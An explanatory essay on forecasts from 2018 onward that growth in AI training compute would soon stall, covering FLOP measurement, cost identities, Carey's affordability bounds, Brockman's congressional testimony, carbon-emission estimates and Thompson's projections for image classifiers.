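# The record of forecasts that AI compute growth would soon stall

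## How training compute is measured and what a stall forecast claims

In January 2022, researchers at Georgetown University forecast that growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI models would break from its trend within three years. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, increasing fivefold each year.

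Both can be right, because the Georgetown forecast concerned a specific growth rate, much faster than fivefold a year, and that rate did end. Much of the confusion about such forecasts comes from mixing up rates, costs and claims that sound alike.

Training, the stage of development in which an AI model learns from data, takes more computation than any other stage (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). "Compute" means computing power, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, normally counting only the final training run. Larger runs have tended to produce better models, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. A stall forecast is a claim that growth in the training compute of the largest models must slow sharply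 or stop within a few years. Between 2018 and 2023, a number of researchers, think tanks and company executives made such forecasts, citing cost, chip supply, energy or engineering limits.

### Units and growth rates

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, an amount called a petaFLOP/s-day. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which started the debate, used petaFLOP/s-days and rounded the unit to 10^20 operations. Later work mostly uses plain FLOP. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, or some 3,500 petaFLOP/s-days.

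A frontier run is a training run among the largest of its time. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. It had earlier used a different definition, and switching to the top ten made the measured trend noticeably faster.

Forecasters usually state growth as a doubling time. A doubling time of *d* months equals a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*d*.

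| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 3 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | 1,500x | 205,000x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | 120x | 3,000x |
| 6 months | 4x | 64x | 1,000x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | 2.8x | 5.7x |

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The dashboard's figure for the doubling time since 2020 is 5.2 months. Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, has a doubling time of 24 months. Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 70 times as much as compute that doubles every 5.2 months.

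### Two identities

Nearly every stall forecast rests on one of two identities. The first describes the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

For example, AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that training ran at a third of that peak, which gives a total of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

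That assumed third is the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and that few workloads divide perfectly among thousands of processors. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent, so utilisation could double or triple at best. Duration is limited too, because a developer who trains a model for years ends up using old chips and finishing late. Over any long period, growth therefore has to come mainly from more and faster chips. Forecasts about chip supply, electricity and the engineering of large clusters (groups of chips that work as a single system) all concern the quantities in this identity.

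The cost forecasts use the other one:

training compute = money spent × computation per dollar

Training compute can grow faster than price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, only while spending on training also grows. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for a run this year and wants each year's run to be five times as large as the last, while price-performance improves 1.5-fold a year. Next year's run costs $10 million × 5 / 1.5, or about $33 million. The one after costs $111 million, and the one after that $370 million. If the developer keeps the budget at $10 million, its runs can grow only 1.5-fold a year.

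The real figures are close to these invented ones. The dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Their product is 5.2, while measured compute grows 5-fold a year. The close fit is partly luck, because the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023.

To predict when growth will stall, a forecaster also needs a spending ceiling, the most that anyone would pay. If the ceiling is $10 billion, the invented developer reaches it in 5.7 years. If it tried to sustain OpenAI's 11.5-fold pace, its spending would have to grow 7.7-fold a year and would reach the ceiling in 3.4 years. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to $100 billion, would delay the stall by 1.9 years at the slower pace and 1.1 years at the faster one.

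The cost argument is persuasive because even a large error in the estimated ceiling barely changes the forecast date. But the calculation assumes that growth continues at full speed until compute reaches the ceiling. If growth slows from 11.5-fold to fivefold along the way, compute reaches the ceiling years later and keeps rising quickly until then.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Some developers publish their training compute. When they don't, others can estimate it with the hardware identity or by counting operations. For a standard language model, the operation count is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments it reads. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections, takes about four. Counting operations for AlexNet gives 4.7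 × 10^17 FLOP, very near the hardware estimate of 5 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and it checked most of its figures with the researchers who had built the models.

Neither method works well when the developer keeps the details private, and GPT-4 is the standard example. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database, says the GPT-4 figure rests on secondhand reports, from which Epoch roughly inferred the hardware and the length of the run. For other models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both public, then uses those curves to find the compute that would explain the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch advises leaving such estimates out of research on how scores depend on compute, because they are derived from that relationship.

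Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by their 90 per cent confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. The central figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the interval runs from about 6 × 10^23 to about 6 × 10^26. The low end is twice the compute used for GPT-3, and the high end is more than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch gives for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in its records. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 equals a little over two years of growth.

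Errors this large make short-term forecasts very hard to grade, because nobody can tell from a couple of speculative estimates whether growth slowed last year. These errors matter much less over long periods. If the measured 10,000-fold growth since 2020 were wrong by the full factor of 31, the true rate would still be between 2.7-fold and ninefold a year. The data can therefore rule out a stall over six years, but they are much less reliable for distinguishing fourfold annual growth from fivefold.

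Measured compute also depends on what is counted. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision (the number of bits used to represent each number), and leaving out experimental branches that the developer discards. Epoch AI points out that the usual measures also miss other work that improves a model, such as using one model to generate training data for another. A company that moved its chips from final training runs to this kind of work would appear to be slowing down while using as much compute as before.

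### Three kinds of cost

GPT-4's training cost has at least two defensible estimates, which differ by a factor of twenty. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of buying the hardware at $800 million and the amortised training cost at $40 million.

The amortised cost of a run is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the cost of energy. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value in a year, because newer chips offer more performance for the money, and they charged each run for the value lost while it used the chips. A three-month run is therefore charged about 8 per cent of the cluster's value at the start of the run, and the chips then go on to other work. Pricing the same chip-hours at public cloud rates gives figures about twice as high on average, which Cottier and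 colleagues think overstate what large developers pay.

All of this covers only the final training run. The same paper estimates that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, and that staff account for 29 to 49 per cent of the total development cost of the four models it examined. The gap between total compute and final-run compute can be far larger for a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including roughly $500 million on the final runs of released models. The $5 billion also covers basic research and other work that belongs to no single model.

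Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets, such as data centres and their chips, for every purpose, including serving customers. Epoch AI reports that this spending is approaching $1 trillion a year for AI, and organisations other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. Annual capital expenditure is about 2,000 times that amount, and people cite both figures in arguments about "what AI costs".

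A trillion dollars of capital expenditure bears on whether companies could afford a $10 billion training run, but it does not refute a forecast that no single run will cost that much. Confusing purchase cost with amortised cost is a subtler error. GPT-4's two costs differ twentyfold, so if costs rise 3.5-fold a year, a forecaster who measures today's run by one and the ceiling by the other will misdate the stall by about 2.4 years.

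### What a stall forecast can claim

The weakest stall forecast is that a specific trend will end, for example that by some date compute will no longer double every 3.4 months. A stronger forecast is that growth will slow significantly, for example to the pace of improvements in price-performance alone. The strongest is that developers will stop building larger models, either because they can't or because the results no longer justify the cost.

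If scaling stops being practical, growth has slowed, and if growth has slowed enough, the trend has broken. The reverse implications do not hold. A fall from 11.5-fold to fivefold annual growth breaks the 3.4-month doubling trend, but the largest run is still 120 times bigger after three years. Epoch AI found a similar slowdown around 2018, after which frontier compute grew about fourfold a year. Forecasts that the trend would break were therefore right, while forecasts that large models would soon stop growing were wrong, though both may have relied on the same calculation.

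The claims also need different evidence. A forecast of a trend break must give a rate and a date, and a fitted line can then settle whether it was right. Testing a claimed slowdown requires comparing two periods using the same definition of a frontier run. It is harder to judge whether scaling is still practical, because compute figures show that developers kept spending but not whether the results were worth the money.

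Stall forecasts also differ in whether they give a prediction or an upper bound. If the trend ends after two years, the prediction "the trend will end in about ten years" is wrong, but the bound "the trend can last at most ten years" still holds, because only a trend that continued past year ten would refute it. Forecasters generally get a bound by assuming that a developer could spend some enormous sum, perhaps a percentage of national income, and calculating when continuing the trend would cost more than that. Such a bound is easy to get right but not very informative, because it allows the trend to end at any earlier time. It can fail only if spending passes the assumed maximum, a dollar buys more computation than the forecaster expected, or the arithmetic is wrong. Readers who remember only the "ten years" mistake the bound for a prediction.

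## The 3.4-month doubling of 2018 and the first calculations that it could not last

On 16 May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and compute*, the source of the 3.4-month doubling time. By mid-July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, had told Congress that the trend would continue for five years. By then Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had calculated that it could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and that private companies would drop out before Brockman's five years were up.

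### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of the largest data centre, because it considered this the number most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Its chart showed fifteen results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. The headline comparison was between AlexNet, which used about 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind released in October 2017, which used about 1,860. That is a rise of roughly 300,000-fold, or 18 doublings, in a little over five years.

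Some of the data points are less reliable than others. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI had details of a research version and knew that the production version had used far more data, so it multiplied its estimate by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100. If the series ended with that system, four years after AlexNet, the doubling time would still be about 3.5 months, but without the multiplier it would be closer to 5.5. OpenAI also counted the training of 12,800 separate networks, in a search for good network designs, as one data point.

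The figure of 3.4 months is a small correction. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves OpenAI's original wording, which gave 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling under Moore's law, which would have produced only a 12-fold rise. The chart's caption, which AI Impacts also copied, gave 3.43 months, so the change to 3.4 looks like better rounding. OpenAI's comparison now uses a two-year doubling under Moore's law and a sevenfold rise. Carey and Brockman both used 3.5 months. Over five years, compute grows 145,000-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months and 205,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4.

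OpenAI attributed most of the growth in compute to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, though custom chips had also helped. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, while large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. When OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959, it found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The fast trend was about five years old and followed half a century of slower growth.

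OpenAI thought that, on balance, the trend might continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Startups were promising more efficient chips within a year or two, and researchers could combine several methods of spreading work across many chips. Companies also used most of their neural-network compute for inference, or running finished models, and could move some of those chips to training. Cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit the efficiency of each. But the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI considered absolute limits far away.

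Unless chips got cheaper, compute that doubled every 3.4 months would have reached the limit of world hardware spending in about five years. OpenAI estimated that the hardware behind the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. Five years of the trend multiplies compute by 205,000, so a $5 million cluster in 2018 would have become a cluster of about $1 trillion in 2023, as much as the world spent on computer hardware in a year.

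### Carey's calculation

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, properly calculated how long the trend would be affordable, using how fast the cost of a training run was rising, what a run already cost, and the most that anyone would pay.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in 0.97 years. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but on recent figures it was falling tenfold only about every 12 years. Cheaper chips therefore offset little of the growth in compute. Using both rates, Carey found that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

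Carey used AlphaGo Zero for the starting cost, which he estimated at $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He chose that figure because two estimated ranges meet there. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the hardware cost up to $35 million, and DeepMind also used it for other work, which suggested $10–30 million for the project. For the second range, Carey calculated that the final run would have cost $35 million at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU, its own AI chip. He guessed that Google's internal cost was a tenth of that, which put the whole project at $3–10 million.

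He then set two ceilings on spending for a single experiment. The United States government might spend 1 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion. The Manhattan Project had cost about 1 per cent, and NASA about half a per cent a year at the height of Apollo. A private company might spend $20 billion, roughly the entire annual research budget of Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion).

The general formula is

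years left = headroom ÷ yearly growth of run cost

with both quantities in orders of magnitude. Headroom is log10(ceiling ÷ present cost). The yearly growth of run cost is the growth of compute minus the growth of price-performance. Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude, and each of them takes 1.1 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI reused the method in 2022.

| Ceiling | Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Carey's result | With the arithmetic corrected |
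|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, private | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| $200 billion, government | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $200 billion, with hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

The last column accounts for a mistake Carey made. He took 0.97 to be the orders of magnitude by which compute grows each year, but it is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. The correct growth rate is 1/0.97, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting 0.08 or 0.25 for cheaper chips gives a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 to 1.28 years. His conclusion, rounded to 3.5–4.5 years for companies and 5–6 for government, barely changes.

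The "10" in Carey's headline range of 3.5 to 10 years comes from the last row. For the trend to last that long, a government would have to spend 1 per cent of GDP on one experiment, chip prices would have to fall at the faster of the two historical rates, and specialised hardware would have to make computation a further thousand times cheaper. Carey had no particular reason to expect the thousandfold gain. He included it to show that even this would add only 3 or 4 years.

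For the same reason, mistakes about the ceiling change the result little. For example, the Manhattan Project's $2 billion cost was spread over three years but compared with a single year's GDP, so the average was closer to a third of a per cent of GDP a year. Cutting Carey's government ceiling to a third of its value brings the date forward by only about half a year.

If compute had grown fourfold a year from the start and Carey's other assumptions were unchanged, companies would have reached $20 billion after 6.4 to 9.4 years.

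Carey said that he was giving upper bounds and that the trend might end sooner, for instance if AI research turned out to be less useful than people hoped. He also suggested in passing that Moore's law could take over again after the trend ended, with the largest experiments continuing to grow slowly. The cost calculation doesn't support that suggestion, because it doesn't show that growth must drop from tenfold a year to the rate at which chips get cheaper while companies still have unspent money.

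*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shortened the estimate of how long the trend could last by pointing out that AlphaGo Zero was already 17 months old. If the trend had continued since then, companies could sustain it for only about another 2.5 years. A commenter raised a good objection to treating chip prices as independent of demand. Buyers who wanted huge numbers of processors would prompt manufacturers to build more factories, and unit costs usually fall as cumulative production rises, so the spending would itself make some further growth affordable.

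### Brockman's testimony

Two weeks before Carey's post, on 26 June 2018, Brockman testified to two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. Carey quotes him as saying of the trend, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Brockman added that the forecast assumed only proven hardware technologies and no quantum or optical breakthrough.

An illustration in the U.S. House of Representatives transcript shows that by "this" he meant growth at the full rate. If a phone battery that lasts a day had improved as much as training compute had since 2012, it would last 800 years, and after five more years of progress it would last 100 million years. That second increase is a factor of 125,000, close to the 145,000 that a 3.5-month doubling time produces in five years.

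Brockman's written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is more careful. In it, he says that OpenAI expects the trend to continue, but he applies the five years to a different claim, that existing technology "allows for substantial increases in compute each year". That claim would hold even if growth were much slower than fourfold. As evidence, he says that OpenAI knew of more than 45 startups building AI computers, most of them using proven technology.

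Neither statement included the cost of the runs. At Carey's starting cost and the corrected growth rates, a run that kept to the trend would have cost between $80 billion and $550 billion by mid-2023. For it to cost no more than $20 billion, the startups' chips would have had to beat the existing price trend by a factor of 4 to 28, and Brockman gave no figure for the improvement he expected. Carey called the prediction bold. By his estimate, companies would have fallen behind the trend before the five years were up, and even the government could have kept pace for only about one more year.

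### What happened to the trend and the budgets

Brockman's spoken forecast was far too high. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, his 125,000-fold rise implies a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, which came out that year, is a thousandth of that, and the top of its wide range is a thirtieth. The trend seems to have ended around 2018, since GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. It may already have been over when Brockman and Carey were arguing about how long it would last.

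Carey's bound held, since the trend ended before anyone ran out of money. When Cottier and colleagues reviewed training costs in 2024, GPT-4 still had the highest amortised cost of any publicly announced run, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Carey's private ceiling was $20 billion, 500 times GPT-4's cost. His figures include preliminary experiments and theirs do not, but even if GPT-4's cost is quadrupled to allow for that, the ceiling is more than a hundred times higher. Even the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware was only a twenty-fifth of the ceiling. Costs have risen since then. In *The price of the frontier*, a chart that draws on Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, Poleg puts the costliest run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times GPT-4's cost but still far below Carey's ceiling.

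The trend ended before anyone tested the budget limit. Spending grew too slowly to sustain it, although any large technology company could have spent many times more. To stay on trend, the cost of the largest run would have had to rise six- to ninefold every year. Epoch AI, summarising the same cost study, reports that costs actually grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. At that pace, the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 and reach Carey's private ceiling around 2030.

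*On AI and Compute* had come closer to the actual constraint by suggesting that firms might be reluctant to change their research budgets drastically, because money for AI would have to come out of other projects. A limit on how fast budgets grow can end a trend long before a limit on their size does. It also leaves room for much more growth afterwards, and frontier compute kept growing about fourfold a year instead of returning to the Moore's law rate that Carey had projected. Carey had also projected that a training run at the private ceiling would use about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The 3.4-month trend would have reached that level in early 2022, but even Grok 4 used less than half as much.

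### Whether fast growth was good news

Many readers had taken OpenAI's finding as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Brockman used it to argue that nobody could rule out the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ben Garfinkel drew the opposite inference in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019. He argued that people already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012, so if that improvement had taken far more compute than they had realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they had thought.

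Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress of those years to roughly 2.8 doublings, while OpenAI's figures put it at about 18. If compute was responsible for the progress, each doubling had contributed less than a sixth of what that person believed. Garfinkel, citing Carey, added that growth this fast was also less sustainable than people had assumed. If compute was a main driver of progress, one should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and expect to be disappointed by how far AI had come by then.

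He considered this the default reading because people read similar figures this way in other fields. Drug companies spend exponentially more on research while developing new drugs at a roughly steady rate, and nobody in the industry regards the rising spending as a promising sign. Anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed to justify doing so.

*On AI and Compute* tried to supply one. It treats capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality. If the estimate of compute goes up, either the estimate of algorithm quality must come down, as Garfinkel supposed, or the estimate of capability must go up. Observers in 2018 judged capability largely by impression, which left some room to raise that estimate. The post concedes that lowering the estimate of algorithm quality is probably the better default, and relies more on a different argument. If human-level ability depends on having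 about as much compute as a human brain, then what matters is when AI systems reach that amount, however poor the returns before then.

Carey had calculated such a date. On the median estimate, simulating a brain through eighteen years of life would take about 7 million petaFLOP/s-days, which the trend would reach within 3.5 years. According to the reply, figures at least a hundred times lower were more appropriate, because simulating the biology of neurons takes far more compute than the useful computation they perform. Garfinkel had anticipated this kind of argument. It requires a sound estimate of the brain's compute, a trend that lasts long enough to reach it, and a reason to think that compute on that scale would be nearly sufficient, and he doubted that anyone could make all three convincing. Even if someone did, OpenAI's data would only bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years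 away to five.

I think the disagreement comes from two ways of forecasting. Someone who reasons from a threshold can disregard low past returns. Someone who extrapolates from past progress can't, but the low returns matter less to that forecast than they first appear to. Learning how much compute lay behind AI's yearly progress doesn't change the pace of that progress, and it changes the forecast only if compute growth is about to slow. For forecasting, Garfinkel's argument therefore depends mostly on his second point, where he inferred a slowdown in AI progress from the end of one trend without asking how fast compute would grow afterwards. Growth fell from about 3.5 doublings a year to about 2. By his own reasoning, that should have cut compute's contribution to yearly progress by a little over 40 per cent, which is a real loss but far from a stall.

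The effect on progress as a whole would be smaller still. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch AI's measurements of training compute, guesses that compute and better methods contribute about equally to how well models perform on practical tasks. OpenAI's own appendix includes an early example of a better method, the transformer network design that GPT-3 later used. A June 2017 paper introduced it with a training run of 0.089 petaFLOP/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much. OpenAI listed the transformer among recent results that had needed only modest compute, and left it out of the trend.

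## Arguments from energy use, carbon emissions and cost, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 researchers began to count the electricity use and carbon dioxide emissions of large training runs, and several called the growth of compute unsustainable. The word can mean either that a practice does harm or that it cannot continue. Carey had asked whether developers could keep increasing compute, and when their money would run out. Most of the new work was about harm, but readers and some of the researchers took it as evidence that growth would soon have to stop.

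### The five-car estimate

The most famous number from these years comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The paper estimated that a neural architecture search emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. In such a search, a computer trains many candidate networks to find a better design.

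They trained published language models for up to a day, recorded how much power the chips and memory drew, and scaled the result up to the training time that each model's developers had reported. They multiplied this by 1.58, the world average for cooling and other data-centre overheads, to estimate total energy use, and multiplied that by 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the American average, to estimate emissions. By this method, training the larger version of the transformer, the 2017 design that OpenAI had left out of its compute trend, used 201 kilowatt-hours and emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide. One passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco emits about ten times as much.

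The search's energy use was harder to estimate from outside Google. Google researchers had reported that their search for an improved transformer, the Evolved Transformer, took 979 million training steps. Training the large transformer once takes 300,000 steps, so the search appeared equivalent to 3,263 full training runs. At 84 hours each on eight graphics chips, those runs would take 274,120 hours and use 656 megawatt-hours (MWh).

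Another row of the same table suggests that this was too high. At cloud prices, the search would have cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million on graphics chips, but only $44,000 to $147,000 on the TPUs actually used. Strubell and colleagues gave no emissions figure for the TPU version because the chips' power draw was not public.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) used Google's own records. The search had run on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days, used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, an 88th of Strubell and colleagues' estimate. Most of the error arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed that Google trained every candidate at full size. Google had tested the candidates on a small stand-in task and trained only the winners at full size, so this assumption made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of just under five came from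 differences in the chips and the data center. The electricity was no cleaner than the American average.

Readers then made the error much bigger by treating the search's emissions as those of training one model. A search happens once, and anyone can reuse the design it finds. Training the finished Evolved Transformer on TPUs emitted about 14 kilograms, or 2.4 after deducting Google's purchases of clean energy. Yet VentureBeat's *Facebook VP: AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) applied the five-car comparison to training systems like OpenAI's GPT-2, for which Strubell and colleagues had published no emissions figure.

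The correction did not show that training was clean. Patterson and colleagues also calculated the footprint of five large language models, at Strubell's suggestion.

| Training work | When it ran | Electricity (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer search, as estimated in 2019 | – | 656 | 284 |
| The same search, from Google's records | December 2018 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| T5 (Google) | September 2019 | 86 | 47 |
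| Meena (Google) | December 2019 | 232 | 96 |
| GShard-600B (Google) | April 2020 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | October 2020 | 179 | 72 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 1,287 | 552 |

The calculation for GPT-3 starts with 10,000 chips drawing 330 watts each for 14.8 days, adds 10 per cent for overheads and applies the average carbon intensity of American electricity. Strubell and colleagues had greatly overstated the emissions of the search, but by this calculation a single training run the following year emitted nearly twice their estimate.

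The table also shows that a model's size and its training energy are only loosely related. GShard has 619 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-3, but uses only 0.25% of them on each token. Training it took about a fiftieth of the electricity used to train GPT-3.

### Why the emissions did not stop anyone

Strubell and colleagues worried most about who could afford to do research. For one language-analysis model, they found logs of 4,789 training jobs over six months. At cloud prices, training the model once cost at most $175, but the whole project cost $103,000 to $350,000. They calculated that buying the hardware for the project would have cost about $145,000, and they recommended that governments pay for shared computing centres.

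Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the practice they objected to a name, "Red AI", meaning research that buys better results with massive computation. They wrote its cost as

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments. Each factor brought diminishing returns. A steady gain in accuracy needed exponentially larger models, and adding data or experiments followed a similar pattern. In a sample of 60 conference papers, between 75 and 90 per cent at each conference aimed mainly at accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report the number of operations behind each result, so that efficiency would count as an achievement too. A later literature review, *Green AI* (2025), found that scholars still widely cite their definition.

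None of these arguments forecast a stall in compute growth. Schwartz and colleagues expected the financial cost and environmental impact of larger models to keep rising, because spending more still improved results, and they left open whether a saturation point existed. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked how big was too big. They recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first and looking for alternatives to ever larger language models, but this advice gives no reason to expect that developers would follow it.

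Developers pay for electricity but not for the damage its emissions cause, and electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Training GPT-3 took about 3.6 million chip-hours, which would have cost $2.6 million to $8.8 million to rent at the prices Strubell and colleagues used for the same type of chip. At the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour they assumed, the electricity would have cost about $154,000. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne on the run's 552 tonnes of emissions would have added only $55,000. Someone who thinks those emissions unjustified can argue for restraint or regulation, but without either, the emissions do almost nothing to limit the next training run.

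### The $100 billion image classifier

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that progress along current lines was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that these limits would soon constrain a range of applications.

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and Thompson and colleagues argued that the number of parameters must grow in step with the number of examples. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows with the square of the number of examples. In statistical theory, error falls at best in proportion to the inverse square root of that number. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the examples, four times the parameters and 16 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues defined performance as the inverse of the error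 rate, so compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance.

Thompson and colleagues drew on 1,058 research papers, and their most detailed analysis concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. They plotted each model's error rate against the computation needed for one pass through the network, on logarithmic axes, and fitted a straight line. Its slope was −0.11, so ten times the computation went with an error rate about 22 per cent lower. Inverting the slope implies that compute rises with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error takes 512 times the compute. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from the 7th power to roughly the 14th, or from 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. Compute explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance.

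Few papers in the other fields reported computation per pass, so Thompson and colleagues also used a cruder measure, training compute estimated from the hardware without allowing for utilisation. On this measure, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering, and around 50 for object detection, named-entity recognition and machine translation. A fitted line as flat as those last three is nearly useless for extrapolation, because a tiny change in slope changes the result by many orders of magnitude.

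They then projected what better scores would require by fitting a polynomial curve and an exponential curve to past data. They reported both because they fit about equally well.

| ImageNet error rate | Curve | Compute (FLOP) | Emissions (pounds) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5%, the best at the time | polynomial | 10^23 | 10^6 | $1 million |
| 5% | polynomial | 10^28 | 10^10 | $100 billion |
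| 5% | exponential | 10^36 | 10^19 | $10^19 |
| 1% | polynomial | 10^37 | 10^20 | $10^20 |
| 1% | exponential | 10^129 | 10^112 | $10^112 |

In a 2021 *IEEE Spectrum* article, Thompson and his co-authors presented their polynomial projection for a 5 per cent error rate to a general audience. Training such a model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month, according to a passage quoted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend that much, and used the estimate to argue that developers would have to find much more efficient methods or see progress stagnate.

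Patterson and colleagues trace this projection to Strubell's estimates and treat it as a result of the same error. But at the rate calculated for GPT-3, 10^28 FLOP would emit about 18 million tonnes, several times the 4.5 million in the table, so the emissions figure does not look too high for that much compute. The estimate that anyone would need 10^28 FLOP is doubtful.

That estimate depends heavily on which of the two exponents one uses. Going from 11.5 to 5 per cent cuts the error by a factor of 2.3. Raised to the 14th power, 2.3 is about 116,000, which matches the hundred-thousandfold increase in the table. Raised to the ninth power, the paper's main finding, it is only about 1,800. The run would then take roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $2 billion at the paper's prices. Grok 4 has already used more than twice that much compute, at an estimated cost of $490 million. If the exponential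 curve is right, reaching 5 per cent would take a hundred million times more compute than the magazine reported. The data couldn't show which of these outcomes was likely.

The $100 billion estimate also assumes 2020 hardware. Thompson and colleagues' figures imply about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, while the estimates for Grok 4 imply about 10^18, so cheaper computing alone cuts the price to around $10 billion. Their own regression suggested that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Six years at that rate would cut the price further, to about $100 million. They doubted that this gain applied in full to the most accurate models, and they may have been right. But a projection that leaves out both kinds of progress gives only the 2020 cost of a 5 per cent error rate, which is of little use for predicting when developers will have to stop increasing compute.

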